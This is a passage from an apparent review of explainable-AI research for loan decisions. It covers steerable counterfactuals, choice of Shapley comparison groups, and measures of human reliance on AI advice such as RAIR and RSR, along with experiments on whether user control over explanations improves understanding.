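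Thirty-three of the 41 participants chose plans that reflected their own settings, and eight chose default plans. Of the 63 plans chosen, 49 reflected a difficulty setting and 44 reflected an allowed range. Twelve people capped the number of changes. Participants took an average of 8 minutes and 38 seconds to find a satisfactory plan, and the median participant went through three rounds of five plans.

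These figures suggest that people liked personalized plans, but not how much. By the third round, ten of the 15 plans offered were personalized, so someone choosing at random would have picked a personalized one two times in three. Participants could stop after the first round, though, and most kept going. The study had no control group, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people pretending to need a loan may behave differently from real applicants.

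Users' disagreement about what they could change is stronger evidence for letting them choose the settings. Six of the chosen plans came from settings where users rated the loan amount very easy to change, and nine came from settings where they rated it impossible to change, so no single default could suit both groups. But the controls took some learning. Of the participants who set an allowed range, 88% adjusted it again immediately. Participants rated the tool 5.02 out of 7 for ease of use, and some said it was hard to learn.

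The study did not measure reliance, since participants didn't have to decide whether to accept the model's prediction. It came closest when it asked about strange suggestions, which seven participants reported, including a plan to borrow $13 *more* to get approved. Such plans come from oddities in the model itself. Thirty-two participants also tried hypothetical values, although the task didn't require it, and one discovered that the model would approve a loan for a wedding but not for home improvement. A loan officer who noticed something like this would have good reason to look more closely at a refusal.

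### Choosing the comparison group

For feature attributions, the most important setting is the comparison group. In a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds up the results, the contribution of a feature is:

contribution = model's weight × (applicant's value − group's average)

Suppose the model's weight for income is 0.1 and the applicant earns $40,000, entered in thousands as 40. If the applicant is compared with a group that earns $50,000 on average, income contributes 0.1 × (40 − 50) = −1.0, which counts against the applicant. If the group earns $35,000 on average, income contributes 0.1 × (40 − 35) = +0.5, which counts in the applicant's favor.

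Most models are not linear, so many methods use Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The software starts with a reference applicant, switches the features one by one to the real applicant's values, and records how much the score changes each time. The order of the switches can matter, so a feature's attribution is the average of its changes over all possible orders. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) prove that when the reference is a group, each feature's attribution is the average of its attributions against the individual members. They argue that the person who wants the explanation should choose the group deliberately.

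They illustrate this with a high-income borrower whom a LendingClub model refused. The model estimated the borrower's default risk at 0.28, compared with averages of 0.14 for all applicants and 0.05 for accepted ones. When the borrower was compared with all applicants, income, credit score and debt-to-income ratio each added 0.00 to the risk. When the borrower was compared with accepted applicants, income and credit score each added 0.02, and the debt-to-income ratio added 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts was the largest factor in both comparisons. An officer who saw only the first comparison would have thought that three of the model's five features had nothing to do with the refusal.

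The usual default compares a prediction with the average over all the data, which may not be the comparison the user wants. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that there may be no realistic case that gets the average score, so nobody would have expected that score. Averaging can also hide large effects in opposite directions. In a model of bicycle rentals, Merrick and Taly found that the hour of the day contributed very little on average but was the largest factor in over 60% of the individual comparisons.

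Albini, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, recommend comparing an applicant who seeks recourse with similar people who were accepted. Someone with a new account and no mortgage learns more from a comparison with accepted customers in the same position than with customers in general, many of whom own homes. They also add an arrow to each feature, because a feature's contribution alone doesn't show whether the applicant should raise or lower its value. Their method did best on a computed measure of how well attributions point toward a different decision, but they did not test it with people.

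Some differences between groups may only be noise. To save time, software often compares the applicant with a sample of the group, and *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) warns that different samples can produce different explanations. With 100 reference cases, Merrick and Taly estimated the contribution of the hour at −10 rentals, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15. The interval narrowed to 0.0 to 5.1 when they used their full test set. If an officer switches groups and income's contribution changes sign, showing the interval would help the officer judge whether another sample from the same group would have produced the same change.

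It is less clear that a better comparison leads to better decisions. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested eight versions of Shapley values that differ in their reference data. Thirty-seven people, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. No version reliably improved accuracy over having no explanation, but the versions affected how clear people found the explanation and how confident they felt. When the reference set every feature to zero, people had about half the usual odds of calling the explanation clear. When the reference was the average case, their odds of reporting higher confidence were about 1.5 times as high as with no explanation.

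The researchers assigned the versions, so the study doesn't show what happens when users choose one themselves. But it suggests that picking the most convincing version may not make a decision more accurate.

### When is a steered explanation still faithful?

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects what the model computed. A steered counterfactual is faithful in one important respect, because the suggested change would reverse the prediction. Anyone with access to the model can check this by entering the changed application. Mothilal and colleagues consider this an advantage over methods such as LIME, which describe a simpler approximation of the model. A tool that uses an approximation to speed up its search can still test each suggestion on the original model and discard those that fail, as Wang and colleagues recommend for neural networks.

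The same counterfactual can be unfaithful if the interface makes a broader claim. In the worked example, it is true that "using 15 points less of your card limit would have secured this loan", but it doesn't follow that "your card use was the main reason for the refusal". The interface can say "this was the smallest change" only if it adds "given the difficulties you entered".

A faithful counterfactual can also be unrealistic. GAM Coach treats features as independent. The model's answer is correct for a file in which only card use changes, but an applicant who uses less of a card's limit will probably see their credit score change too.

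An attribution is faithful relative to its comparison group if the contributions add up to the real gap between the applicant's score and the group's average. Both −1.0 and +0.5 are therefore correct contributions for income, each relative to a different comparison group. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) makes the same point about two attributions of one prediction from a simulated physical system, and concludes that nobody can interpret an attribution without knowing its reference. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) recommends always reporting the reference with the result.

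Other settings would make an attribution false. If a slider doubled income's contribution from −1.0 to −2.0, the total would no longer match the model's score. Removing a feature from the list causes a similar problem, because the remaining contributions no longer add up to the whole gap. The interface could show the missing part as "other features", but spreading it over the remaining features would credit them with effects they didn't have.

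The explanation also depends on how the software fills in missing features. Merrick and Taly prove that if it takes the values from a reference group chosen in advance, a feature the model ignores always gets a contribution of zero, whichever group the user picks. Some versions of SHAP instead use values typical of people who share the applicant's known features, which can give credit to a feature the model ignores. Merrick and Taly's example is a toy hiring model that recommends every man and no woman. All the good lifters in their data are men, so this kind of SHAP gives lifting ability as much credit as being male. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, also found that existing methods can credit features the model never uses.

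Even a correct attribution can hide discrimination. Suppose a linear model takes points off for being a woman, and an officer compares a female applicant only with other women. The applicant's value for sex equals the group's average, so sex contributes zero. The officer would need to compare her with men to see the penalty. Someone could choose the comparison group deliberately to conceal it. *RelShap* (2026) cites work by Laberge and colleagues showing that manipulated reference data can substantially distort SHAP explanations.

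### When no counterfactual fits the settings

A user can also set so many restrictions that no permitted change would reverse the decision. Kölmel and colleagues' interface then shows an error message that the settings are too restrictive. However, the search stops after several rounds of little progress or when it reaches its limit, so the message doesn't prove that no counterfactual exists. The interface also requests ten counterfactuals at a time and shows the error if the search finds too few, so the user may never see some valid ones.

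GAM Coach's solver checks every permitted combination of moves, at least implicitly, so if it finds no solution, none exists within the user's limits. Only exclusions, ranges and caps can rule out every solution, because a difficulty of 10 penalizes a change heavily without forbidding it. In the search of Kölmel and colleagues, very high weights could in principle have the same effect as an exclusion. The penalty for failing to reverse the prediction is only 100, so if every valid change had a weighted distance above 100, an unchanged refusal would score better.

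An empty result can be useful to a loan officer if the search is exact. If the officer locks everything except income and the solver finds nothing, no raise within the allowed range would have secured the loan by itself. An applicant who gets an empty result needs to know which restriction to relax. The software could find out by lifting each restriction in turn and searching again, but if two restrictions each block every solution, it would have to lift both.

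## How can reliance on AI be measured?

To tell whether a loan officer relied on the AI, researchers need to know what the officer would have decided without it. An officer who refuses a loan after the AI recommends refusal may have followed the advice or meant to refuse all along. A two-stage design separates these possibilities by having the officer decide alone, see the AI's recommendation and any explanation, and then decide again. The design comes from older research on how people take advice from other people.

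In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) measure reliance by having a person answer, see the AI's advice, and then give a final answer. In a yes-or-no decision, each of these three can be right or wrong, which makes eight possible sequences. They leave out the four in which the person's first answer matches the AI's advice, because a person who then keeps that answer might be relying on their own judgment or on the AI. In the other four, the person has to choose between two answers, one of which is right.

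### Why simpler measures mislead

The simplest measure is how often people agree with the AI. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, give the example of an AI that makes ten recommendations, seven of them right. A person who follows seven of the ten makes ten correct decisions if the three they override are the bad ones, but only four if all three are good. Someone who can't tell good advice from bad would average 5.8 correct decisions.

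Accuracy can also mislead, because people can raise it just by accepting more advice from an AI that is usually right. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine an AI that is right 70% of the time and two explanations that each raise people's accuracy from 50% to 60%. With the first, people follow only 30% of the recommendations, and every one they follow is correct. With the second, they follow 90%, including all the wrong ones, and override only correct ones. An experiment that measured only accuracy would show no difference between the two explanations.

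Chance can also make a small experiment look impressive. In the example with ten recommendations, someone who follows seven at random has an 18% chance of doing better than the AI.

Asking people how much they rely on an AI is a poor substitute for observing what they do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's self-rated reliance and how often they followed the AI's advice, so the ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behavior. Even perfectly correlated ratings would show only how often people follow the AI, not whether they do so at the right times. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people who trusted the AI more were more likely to switch to correct advice, but also less likely to reject incorrect advice.

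In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) found that people relied more on wrong advice when explanations contained examples, even though the examples seemed to make predictions easier to interpret.

### RAIR and RSR

Schemmer and colleagues use two fractions, one for each kind of disagreement:

RAIR = times the person switched to right advice ÷ times the person began wrong and the AI was right

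RSR = times the person held out against wrong advice ÷ times the person began right and the AI was wrong

RAIR stands for relative AI reliance and RSR for relative self-reliance. Both run from 0 to 1, and perfectly calibrated reliance would score 1 on both. A low RAIR means underreliance, and a low RSR means overreliance.

Suppose a bank tests two interfaces on the same cases. In 40 of them, the officer is initially wrong and the AI is right, and in 15 the reverse is true.

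| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to right advice (of 40) | 14 | 24 |
| Holds out against wrong advice (of 15) | 9 | 3 |
| RAIR | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| RSR | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Correct final decisions (of 55) | 23 | 27 |

The officer catches nine of the AI's 15 mistakes with interface A but only three with interface B. The officer still makes four more correct decisions with B, so a bank that looked only at accuracy would choose it.

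With either interface, the officer makes fewer correct decisions than the 40 that would result from accepting every recommendation. Schemmer and colleagues point out that a person outperforms the AI only by rejecting more wrong recommendations than right ones. The officer rejects nine wrong recommendations and 26 right ones with A, and three wrong and 16 right with B.

In their own experiment, 199 online participants judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with AI advice. About half also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the AI. RAIR was 0.39 with these explanations and 0.30 without them, a difference at the edge of statistical significance, while RSR was similar, at 0.69 and 0.72. This is a better result than interface B's because people accepted more correct advice without clearly becoming worse at rejecting wrong advice. Still, final accuracy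 was only 56% with explanations and 54% without, and advice did not make people significantly more accurate than they were alone.

### When is the trade acceptable?

Moving from A to B gains ten correct decisions and loses six. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what each error costs. Suppose a bad loan costs the bank $10,000 and rejecting a good applicant costs it $2,000 in lost profit.

If the AI recommends refusal in all 55 disagreements, B prevents ten more bad loans, which saves $100,000, but turns away six more good applicants, which costs $12,000, leaving the bank $88,000 better off. If the AI recommends approval in all 55, B approves ten more good loans, worth $20,000, but also six more bad ones, which cost $60,000, leaving the bank $40,000 worse off. RAIR and RSR are the same in both cases. The calculation also leaves out the harm to applicants who are wrongly refused.

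Schoeffer and colleagues suggest using F-scores, which researchers can set to penalize following wrong advice more heavily than rejecting right advice. With their example setting, B still scores higher here, at 0.65 to 0.58. Researchers still need to work out how serious each kind of error is in practice, because a preset weight may not reflect it.

B's advantage also depends on the AI staying accurate. Compared with A, B yields on average 0.25 more correct decisions for each disagreement in which the AI is right, and 0.4 fewer for each one in which it is wrong. B therefore yields more correct decisions overall only if right advice outnumbers wrong advice in these disagreements by more than 1.6 to 1. The ratio in the example is about 2.7 to 1. If the AI became less accurate, and was right in 30 of the disagreements and wrong in 25, A would give about 25 correct decisions and B about 23.

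The trade is easier to defend for small, reversible decisions made with a closely monitored model. It is hard to defend when the officer's main job is to catch the AI's mistakes, because B keeps the officer but leaves them mostly unable to catch those mistakes.

### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

RAIR and RSR score each decision in hindsight. If an officer rejects a recommendation that had a 90% chance of being wrong, and the recommendation turns out to be right, the rejection counts as a failure under RAIR. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) starts from probabilities and payoffs instead. It argues that the usual definition of appropriate reliance mixes up following the AI too often or too seldom overall with following it in the wrong cases.

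They define a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person follows the AI. They then imagine an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and picks the one with the higher expected payoff. A second ideal decision-maker has the same knowledge but must follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did. The two losses are:

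reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) ÷ Δ

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − P) ÷ Δ

R is the payoff of the first ideal decision-maker, Rₘ is that of the second, and P is that of the real person. Δ is R minus the payoff from always following the AI or never following it, whichever is higher. This is the most that combining the two sources of advice could add.

Suppose each correct decision in the bank's example earns one point and an ideal officer could spot every AI mistake. Then R is 55, always following the AI earns 40, and Δ is 15. With interface A, the officer follows the AI 20 times. An ideal officer who also followed it 20 times would do so only when it was right and would reject all 15 pieces of wrong advice, earning 35 points. The real officer earns 23, so of the 32 errors, 20 come from following the AI too seldom and 12 from following it in the wrong cases.

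With B, the officer follows the AI 36 times, close to the ideal of 40, but follows 80% of the wrong advice and only 60% of the right advice. An officer who followed the AI 36 times, and only when it was right, would score 51, so four of the 28 errors come from the reliance level and the other 24 come from poor discrimination. Reliance loss falls from 1.33 to 0.27, while discrimination loss doubles from 0.80 to 1.60.

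Real officers could not spot every mistake, because some cannot be detected from the file. Guo and colleagues make the same optimistic assumption in their main analysis, then check their conclusions with a more cautious estimate that groups similar cases. Their method can also account for unequal costs, since the payoffs can be in dollars.

Guo and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Explanations had not improved performance, and Bansal and colleagues suspected overreliance. Guo and colleagues found that participants did follow the AI too often, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Urging these participants to trust the AI less would have done little good. They needed help recognizing which of the AI's answers were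 wrong, and a control for steering explanations would have to provide that help to be useful.

Guo and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Some used a two-stage design, making a prediction before seeing the AI's, and others saw the AI's prediction immediately. Deciding first lowered reliance loss but slightly raised discrimination loss, so the two-stage design changes the behavior that researchers use it to measure. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that people may cling to their first answer, which could explain the low RAIR in their own experiment. If a bank's officers normally see the recommendation as soon as they open a file, a two-stage test may underestimate how readily they follow it.

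Guo and colleagues' method also assumes that the final decision is either the person's original answer or the AI's. It does not cover cases where a loan officer offers a smaller loan after the AI recommends refusal.

### Separating right advice from wrong

Researchers who don't ask participants for a decision before showing them the AI's advice can still report reliance on right and wrong advice separately. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. The AI based its advice on each car's photos and specifications, and was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only this advice. Others also saw the AI's separate conclusions from the photos and the specifications, written explanations, or both.

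| Addition to the interface | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% (no reliable change) |
| Separate conclusions | 69.8% → 74.7% | 41.9% → 35.8% |

Mishra and colleagues found that explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16% because people followed right advice more often. They found no sign that explanations helped people distinguish right advice from wrong. Because the AI was usually right, following it more was enough to raise accuracy, so the accuracy gain alone does not show that people judged the advice better.

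Showing the separate conclusions had almost the same effect when the advice was right, but it also made people worse at catching mistakes. This happened mainly when the AI's conclusions from the photos and the specifications agreed. In those cases, people overrode wrong advice 25.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% when they could not see the separate conclusions. Participants seem to have taken agreement as confirmation, although Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was no more accurate when its two conclusions agreed. Showing the conclusions made no difference when they conflicted.

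Participants who saw both additions were right 66.9% of the time, compared with 61.8% for those who saw neither. Accepting every recommendation would have made them right 75% of the time.

RAIR and RSR can't be calculated from this experiment because participants never decided alone. Someone who accepted the AI's wrong verdict on a price might have reached the same verdict without it. The percentages show how often participants agreed with wrong advice, but not how often the advice changed a correct decision into an incorrect one.

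### What researchers measure now

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that used behavioral measures of appropriate reliance. Twenty used a design with two or more stages. Sixteen reported accuracy, ten reported relative AI reliance (RAIR) and nine reported relative self-reliance (RSR). RAIR measures how often people who start with a wrong answer switch to correct AI advice, and RSR measures how often people who start with a correct answer keep it when the AI's advice is wrong. At least one study therefore reported RAIR without RSR, which can make an interface look like a clear improvement even if it also leads people to accept more wrong advice.

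Ten of the studies classified reliance by comparing the advice with the final decision, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view. If the user and the AI are both initially wrong and the user keeps their answer, this counts as overreliance, even though the advice didn't change the decision. Another ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues. The remaining two measured "dominance", which is how much the technology moves people toward better or worse decisions.

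Measures with the same name can differ. The review defines overreliance as the number of correct first answers that people abandon for wrong advice, divided by all initial disagreements with the AI. In the bank's example, this gives 11% for interface A and 22% for interface B. Dividing only by the cases in which the officer began right and the AI was wrong gives 40% and 80%. Readers can't compare percentages from two studies without checking the denominators.

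The participants and systems also limit what these studies can establish about high-stakes work. Twenty of the 22 studies relied on lay people or online crowd workers, and seven used simulated AI. Most measured one-off interactions, so they can't show whether people learn over time when to overrule the AI.

Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have seldom studied reliance when users can manipulate, contest or change the AI's assistance. To test whether control over the explanation affects reliance, an experiment would need to compare relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) between people who have that control and people who don't. Both groups would also need access to the same information, so that a difference in scores could not simply come from one group having more.

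## Does control help when everyone has the same information?

In many experiments, people with an interactive explanation get more information as well as more control. One loan officer might see a single counterfactual for each refusal, while another generates 20 by changing the settings. If the second officer understands the model better, the bank might get the same benefit by showing officers all 20, without building any controls.

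### Studies that gave one group more to see

In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) asked 199 online participants to study an algorithm for admitting students to a master's program. The algorithm used 15 attributes, such as test scores and grades, to place each applicant in one of four categories, from "strong reject" to "strong accept". Two groups used interactive interfaces that let them change an applicant's attributes and watch the decision update. Two others used static interfaces that only let them browse a fixed set of applicants. One interface of each kind also had a bar chart showing how the attributes added up to the decision. A fifth group saw only a list of the attributes.

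People who could edit applicants' details answered about two more of the 12 quiz questions correctly than people with a static interface. They also rated their own understanding half a point higher on a seven-point scale, but they took nearly five minutes longer. People who saw the bar chart answered about one more question correctly. Neither feature changed how much people trusted the algorithm.

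Editing also gave people better evidence. Someone with an interactive interface could raise an applicant's quantitative test score, leave the other 14 attributes alone and see the effect. People with a static interface would rarely have seen a comparison this clean, because two applicants from a fixed set usually differ in many ways. One quiz question asked whether raising the verbal or the quantitative score from 150 to 165 would help an applicant more, which is easy to learn by trying both. The better scores could therefore come from having control, from seeing more useful examples or from spending longer on the task.

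Kölmel and colleagues say that in this experiment, sliders changed the feature weights in an explanation. But according to Cheng and colleagues, people edited the applicants' details, so the experiment tested a what-if tool rather than steering.

Bove, Aigrain and colleagues (2022) got a different result in *Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations to Improve Understanding*. Eighty people who knew little about AI or insurance advised a fictional customer about the price of her car insurance. They saw cards that each showed how much one detail, such as her car model, raised or lowered the price. Half could also sort the cards and open examples showing what she would pay if a detail were different.

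These additions raised satisfaction from 4.11 to 4.53 on a six-point scale, but did not improve understanding. People with the additions averaged 14.68 out of 22 on a quiz, compared with 15.13 for people without them, and the difference was not significant. One likely reason is that many of the questions were about whether a detail affected Marianne's price, and in which direction. The basic cards already showed this, so people didn't need the price examples to answer those questions.

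Bove and colleagues also tested background text, which included an insurance expert's notes on how each detail can affect a price. People who saw the text scored 15.49 on the quiz, compared with 14.34 for those who did not, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The text also raised satisfaction more than the sorting and examples did. If the bank wants loan officers to understand its model, writing a few good notes may be more worthwhile than building a panel of controls.

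### An experiment with informational parity

Informational parity means that all groups in an experiment can obtain the same information and differ only in who controls it. Kölmel and colleagues aimed for this with their three versions of a counterfactual interface.

The participants were 64 students in technical subjects, about half of them studying computer science. Few knew much about explainable AI. They worked with ten cases, each described by five numbers labeled A to E and an outcome labeled F. The labels had no meaning, so students couldn't guess the answers from existing beliefs about something like income. A, B and C influenced the outcome. D and E were related to each other but had no effect on it.

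The students had 30 minutes to work out which features mattered. In every group, they could choose a case, click a button to see ten counterfactuals, and click again as often as they liked. The groups differed in how the software set the feature weights and exclusions:

- In the fixed group, every feature had the same weight and the software excluded none of them.
- In the system-randomized group, the software picked new weights at random for each click and gave each feature a 15% chance of exclusion.
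- In the user-controlled group, students set the weights and exclusions with sliders.

Afterwards, the students said which features influenced the outcome, predicted the outcomes of new cases and chose the changes most likely to reverse them. Kölmel and colleagues combined the answers into a score out of ten for objective understanding. They expected the system-randomized group to do best, because those students would see varied explanations without having to operate the controls.

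| Average result | Fixed | System-randomized | User-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective understanding (of 10) | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Self-reported understanding (of 7) | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Confidence in the features chosen (of 7) | 4.55 | 4.19 | 4.00 |
| Satisfaction with the explanations (of 7) | 4.60 | 4.79 | 4.88 |
| Frustration | 9.27 | 7.90 | 12.76 |
| Mental demand | 10.09 | 12.43 | 14.61 |
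| Exploration (cases selected plus sets generated) | 62.55 | 98.62 | 124.14 |
| Seconds spent per case | 64.71 | 114.09 | 51.79 |
| Share of feature settings excluded | not available | 14% | 33% |

Students with control explored about twice as much as those in the fixed group, but the two groups did not differ significantly in objective understanding, confidence or satisfaction. The students with control rated their own understanding significantly lower.

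Mental demand was significantly higher in both groups with changing settings than in the fixed group, so at least some of the extra effort seems to come from making sense of varied explanations, regardless of who chooses the settings. Frustration, the other measure of workload, was highest among students who had control and lowest among those whose settings changed at random. The sliders are therefore a more likely source of the frustration than the varied explanations.

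Kölmel and colleagues suggest that students with control excluded features to simplify the task, and that the system-randomized group spent longer on each case because students looked for a reason behind the random settings. In their view, the fixed group's higher self-ratings fit the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand complex systems. They conclude that "more control is not a sufficient condition for more insight".

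The exclusions could also have been a sensible way to test hypotheses. A student who suspected that D and E had no effect could exclude A, B and C and see whether the software could still reverse the outcome. If it couldn't, that would be good evidence that D and E didn't matter. The researchers logged how often students excluded features, but not why. Kölmel and colleagues acknowledge that interviews, or asking students to think aloud, would have shown more about their strategies.

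They recommend that future interfaces tell users what each control can help them find out, start with sensible defaults, and prompt users to try informative examples. A loan officer might see a note beside the exclusion control saying they can use it to test whether the refusal depends on one feature. The experiment did not test any of this guidance, so it shows only that unguided control didn't help these students.

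*The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust* (2025) reports a more favorable result for steering. In a game-like online study, counterfactuals from a method designed around user feedback improved people's learning. The analysis covered 70 of the 101 participants. Because the comparison was with another method, DiCE, the benefit may come from better counterfactuals and not from control over them.

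### How much can 64 students show?

The experiment by Kölmel and colleagues had about 21 students in each group, so it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was large, with a Cohen's f of about 0.40. Cohen's f compares the spread of the group averages with the spread of scores within the groups. Here, 0.40 would mean a gap of roughly 1.5 points out of ten between the best and worst groups if the third group was halfway between them. The experiment could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

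Students with control scored 0.30 points lower than the fixed group, with a 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, from about 1.2 points lower to 0.6 points higher. These results are compatible with a modest benefit or a somewhat larger harm, but they are hard to reconcile with a benefit as large as the one Cheng and colleagues found, equivalent to about 1.7 points on a ten-point scale. The two studies used different quizzes, so the comparison is rough, but it makes unequal information a more plausible explanation for much of the earlier benefit.

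The task may also have been too easy for control to matter. Average scores were above seven in every group, and only five features could affect the outcome. A bank's model might use dozens of features, some of which matter only in combination. An officer might then need to choose settings carefully to learn anything useful, though a larger panel of sliders could be more frustrating.

The experiment also did not measure reliance. The students never received a recommendation that they could accept or reject, so RAIR and RSR cannot be calculated. A loan officer who rates their own understanding lower might check the file more carefully, or might just go along with the AI. Kölmel and colleagues cite earlier research linking high mental workload to overreliance, which is a reason to worry about the second possibility, but they did not test it.

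### Giving two people the same explanations

Parity in this experiment meant similar access to information, but students did not necessarily see the same information. Judging by the averages, students in the system-randomized and user-controlled groups generated more than twice as many sets of counterfactuals as those in the fixed group. The sets also came from different settings.

The groups did not have quite equal access to explanations. Students in the fixed group could never see what happened when the software excluded a feature. In the system-randomized group, the software would exclude features A, B and C together only about once in 300 clicks, while a student with sliders could do it immediately. If control had improved understanding, it would have been unclear whether the improvement came from making choices or from seeing the explanations those choices produced.

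A yoked design solves this problem by pairing each person who makes choices with another who receives exactly what those choices produced. *An In Vivo Study of Self-Regulated Study Sequencing in Introductory Psychology Courses* used this design. Some students chose which practice problem to do next, and each student in the other group received the sequence chosen by someone with a similar pretest score.

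A test of steering could have one loan officer work through a set of applications with full control over the explanations. A second officer would see the same applications and explanations in the same order, along with the settings that produced the explanations. Both would decide on each application before seeing the AI's recommendation and explanations, and again afterward. The AI would be wrong on some applications. A third group would get fixed explanations.

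If both officers in each pair catch more of the AI's mistakes than the third group does, the explanations themselves would account for the improvement, and the bank could show similar ones to everybody. If only the officers with control improve, choosing the settings must matter in some way. If their partners do better than they do, the chosen explanations are useful but operating the controls hinders the officers who do it.

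*Self-controlled practice and nudging during structural learning of a novel control interface*, a study of motor learning, argues that a yoked group is useful only when people with control outperform a group that gets a random sequence, because otherwise there is no benefit to explain. By this reasoning, Kölmel and colleagues did not need a yoked group, since their students with control did not outperform the random group.

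But control could have a benefit and a drawback that cancel out. Students might have chosen informative settings and then learned less from them because the sliders took up their attention. Yoked partners would get the same informative explanations without the sliders, so their results could show a benefit that doesn't appear in the other groups. This is worth testing because students with control were highly frustrated.

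Yoked designs have their own weakness, because the second person sees answers to somebody else's questions. If the first officer suspects that the employment date is wrong, they might ask for counterfactuals that leave time in the job unchanged. A partner who is worried about the income figure may find those explanations irrelevant. The first officer could then do better because the explanations matched their suspicions, even if moving the sliders did not itself help.

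*Effects of adaptive scaffolding on performance, cognitive load and engagement*, a study of support in educational games, notes that a partner may happen to need the same help as the person it was tailored to. The experiment would then understate the value of tailoring. Asking both officers what they wanted to check on each application would help researchers identify the pairs with similar questions.

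Research on learning suggests that choosing can help even when the information is identical, though not always. Markant and Gureckis, in *Is it better to select or to receive?*, compared people who chose examples while learning a category with yoked partners who saw the same sequence. Performance depended on whether people chose or received the examples and on the structure of the problem. MacDonald and Frank (2016) replicated the advantage of active learning. In *Intuitive Experimentation in the Physical World*, people who interacted with a physical scene drew more accurate conclusions than passive observers, but only in some contexts did better than people who watched replays of someone else's interactions. None of these experiments involved explanations of an AI's advice, so they are a reason to run the loan experiment but not a basis for predicting its result.

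### Control over the AI's output

A well-known series of experiments let people change an algorithm's forecasts. The results don't necessarily extend to other kinds of user control, such as control over explanations.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict high-school students' percentile ranks on a math test. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, and earned more for being accurate. The researchers told them the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. In the first experiment, 32% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with 76% when they could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles.

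The second experiment, with 816 online participants, varied how much control people had:

| Largest adjustment allowed | Chose the model | Average adjustment by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | none |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.33 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.61 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.00 |

Letting people adjust the model's forecasts a little made them much more willing to use it, and letting them adjust the forecasts more made no detectable difference. People didn't use all the freedom they had. Participants who could adjust the forecasts made smaller errors overall because more of them used the model, which was usually more accurate than they were.

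That improvement does not show calibrated reliance. In the first two experiments, participants decided whether to use the model before they began forecasting, and the decision applied to every student, so it could not depend on whether a particular forecast was right. In Guo and colleagues' terms, control brought people closer to the best overall level of reliance, but there is no sign that it helped them recognize the model's mistakes.

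The third experiment is a better test, because Dietvorst and colleagues assigned people to a method for the first ten forecasts. Average error was smallest among people who had to accept the model's forecasts. It was slightly but not significantly larger among those who could adjust the forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and significantly larger among those who could adjust them freely. If people had been good at spotting the model's mistakes, their adjustments should have reduced the error.

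People who could adjust the model's forecasts were still more satisfied with the process than people who could not, and a 10-percentile limit on changes left them about as satisfied as complete freedom. They also had more confidence in the model relative to themselves. When they chose a method for the next ten forecasts, 30% decided to use the model without any changes, compared with 12% of those who had been unable to adjust it. Having control therefore made some people more willing to give it up, which is useful if their confidence in the model is justified but dangerous otherwise.

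A tight limit on adjustments works well when the model is better than the person in nearly every case, but Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that it works badly when the person has important information that the model lacks. A loan officer who learns that an applicant has been employed for ten years, not the six months on record, needs to be able to overturn the recommendation. Moving the score by two points would satisfy the officer's wish for some control, but the applicant would still be refused.

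Participants in these experiments were also not told how the model made its forecasts. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) reports a follow-up that examined transparency and adjustability together. It suggests that a tangible sense of control may do more to overcome people's reluctance to use algorithms than showing them how the model works. It still doesn't show whether control helps people judge when to rely on an algorithm.

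*Putting a Human in the Loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) shows that greater use can even come with worse error detection. Participants chose between delegating a decision to an algorithm and delegating it to an equally accurate human. They preferred the algorithm 66% of the time, and the preference rose by seven percentage points when they could monitor and adjust its recommendations. But they were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were least accurate, so the option to adjust made decisions less accurate overall. Sele and Chugunova expect the trade-off between use and accuracy to depend on the algorithm's reliability, the person's expertise, and whether the person can see and understand the data behind a recommendation.

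## Who should decide when an explanation appears?

A bank could show a loan officer an explanation with every AI recommendation, put it behind a button, or have software decide when the officer needs it. This choice affects whether the officer reads the explanation when the AI is wrong, even though the software computes the explanation the same way in each case.

### When is checking worth the effort?

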